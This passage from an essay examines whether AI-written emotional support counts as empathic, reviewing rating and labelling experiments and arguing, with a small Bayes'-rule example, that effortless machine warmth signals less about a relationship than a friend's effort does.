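*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* cites its own ratings as support for this. Readers rated GPT-4's advice higher than human advice for cognitive and motivational empathy, but not for emotional empathy. This is weak support for a claim about what machines can be, because GPT-4 had no clear advantage on emotional empathy even when readers believed a person had written its advice. The result must therefore come from the text. The emotional empathy question also asked whether the author seemed to have experienced "similar emotions or situations", which favours a writer who tells a personal story.

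In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), Perry proposes that human empathy is valuable partly because it changes what we expect from the other person, such as how close the relationship will be and whether they will stand by us later. Automated empathy takes little effort, so, on this account, we can infer less from it.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a new friend would help you in a crisis. Friends who would help send a long, thoughtful message after a bereavement 80% of the time, and friends who wouldn't help do so 20% of the time, because such a message takes effort. If the message arrives, Bayes' rule gives:

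P(would help | message) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If a chat model can write the message in seconds, and both kinds of friend send one 80% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.5, the probability you started with. The wording may be as comforting as before, but you can no longer use it to judge which kind of friend sent it.

Some of the label experiments fit this account better than the one based on feeling. Reis and colleagues found that medical advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI seemed no more empathic than advice labelled as AI alone, although there was still a person involved who could have felt something. Participants in the studies by Rubin and colleagues also gave lower ratings to supposedly human replies when they suspected that AI had helped. (Zhao looked for this second effect in a smaller sample and didn't find a significant one.)

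Perceived effort is harder to reconcile with Perry's view. Wenger and colleagues found that people considered replies more empathic when they thought the responder had put more effort into them, as Perry would expect. But participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. They may have been judging how much work the text would have taken a person. If they meant it literally, people can credit a responder with effort it didn't make.

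The effort that support takes can also put people off asking a friend for it. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a 20-year-old man whose father had died said that he opened up more to ChatGPT because "I didn't feel I was being a burden". He would have learned more about a friendship from a friend's patience, but he might never have opened up to one.

Much of the disagreement depends on what the person wants when they write. Someone who needs to get through the night may reasonably judge a reply by whether it helps, but someone who wants to know whether they matter to another person can't learn that from a chat model, however warmly it is prompted to reply. The experiments mostly compare AI replies with replies from strangers, who have no shared future with the recipient, and leave out friends and relatives, for whom Perry's argument is strongest.
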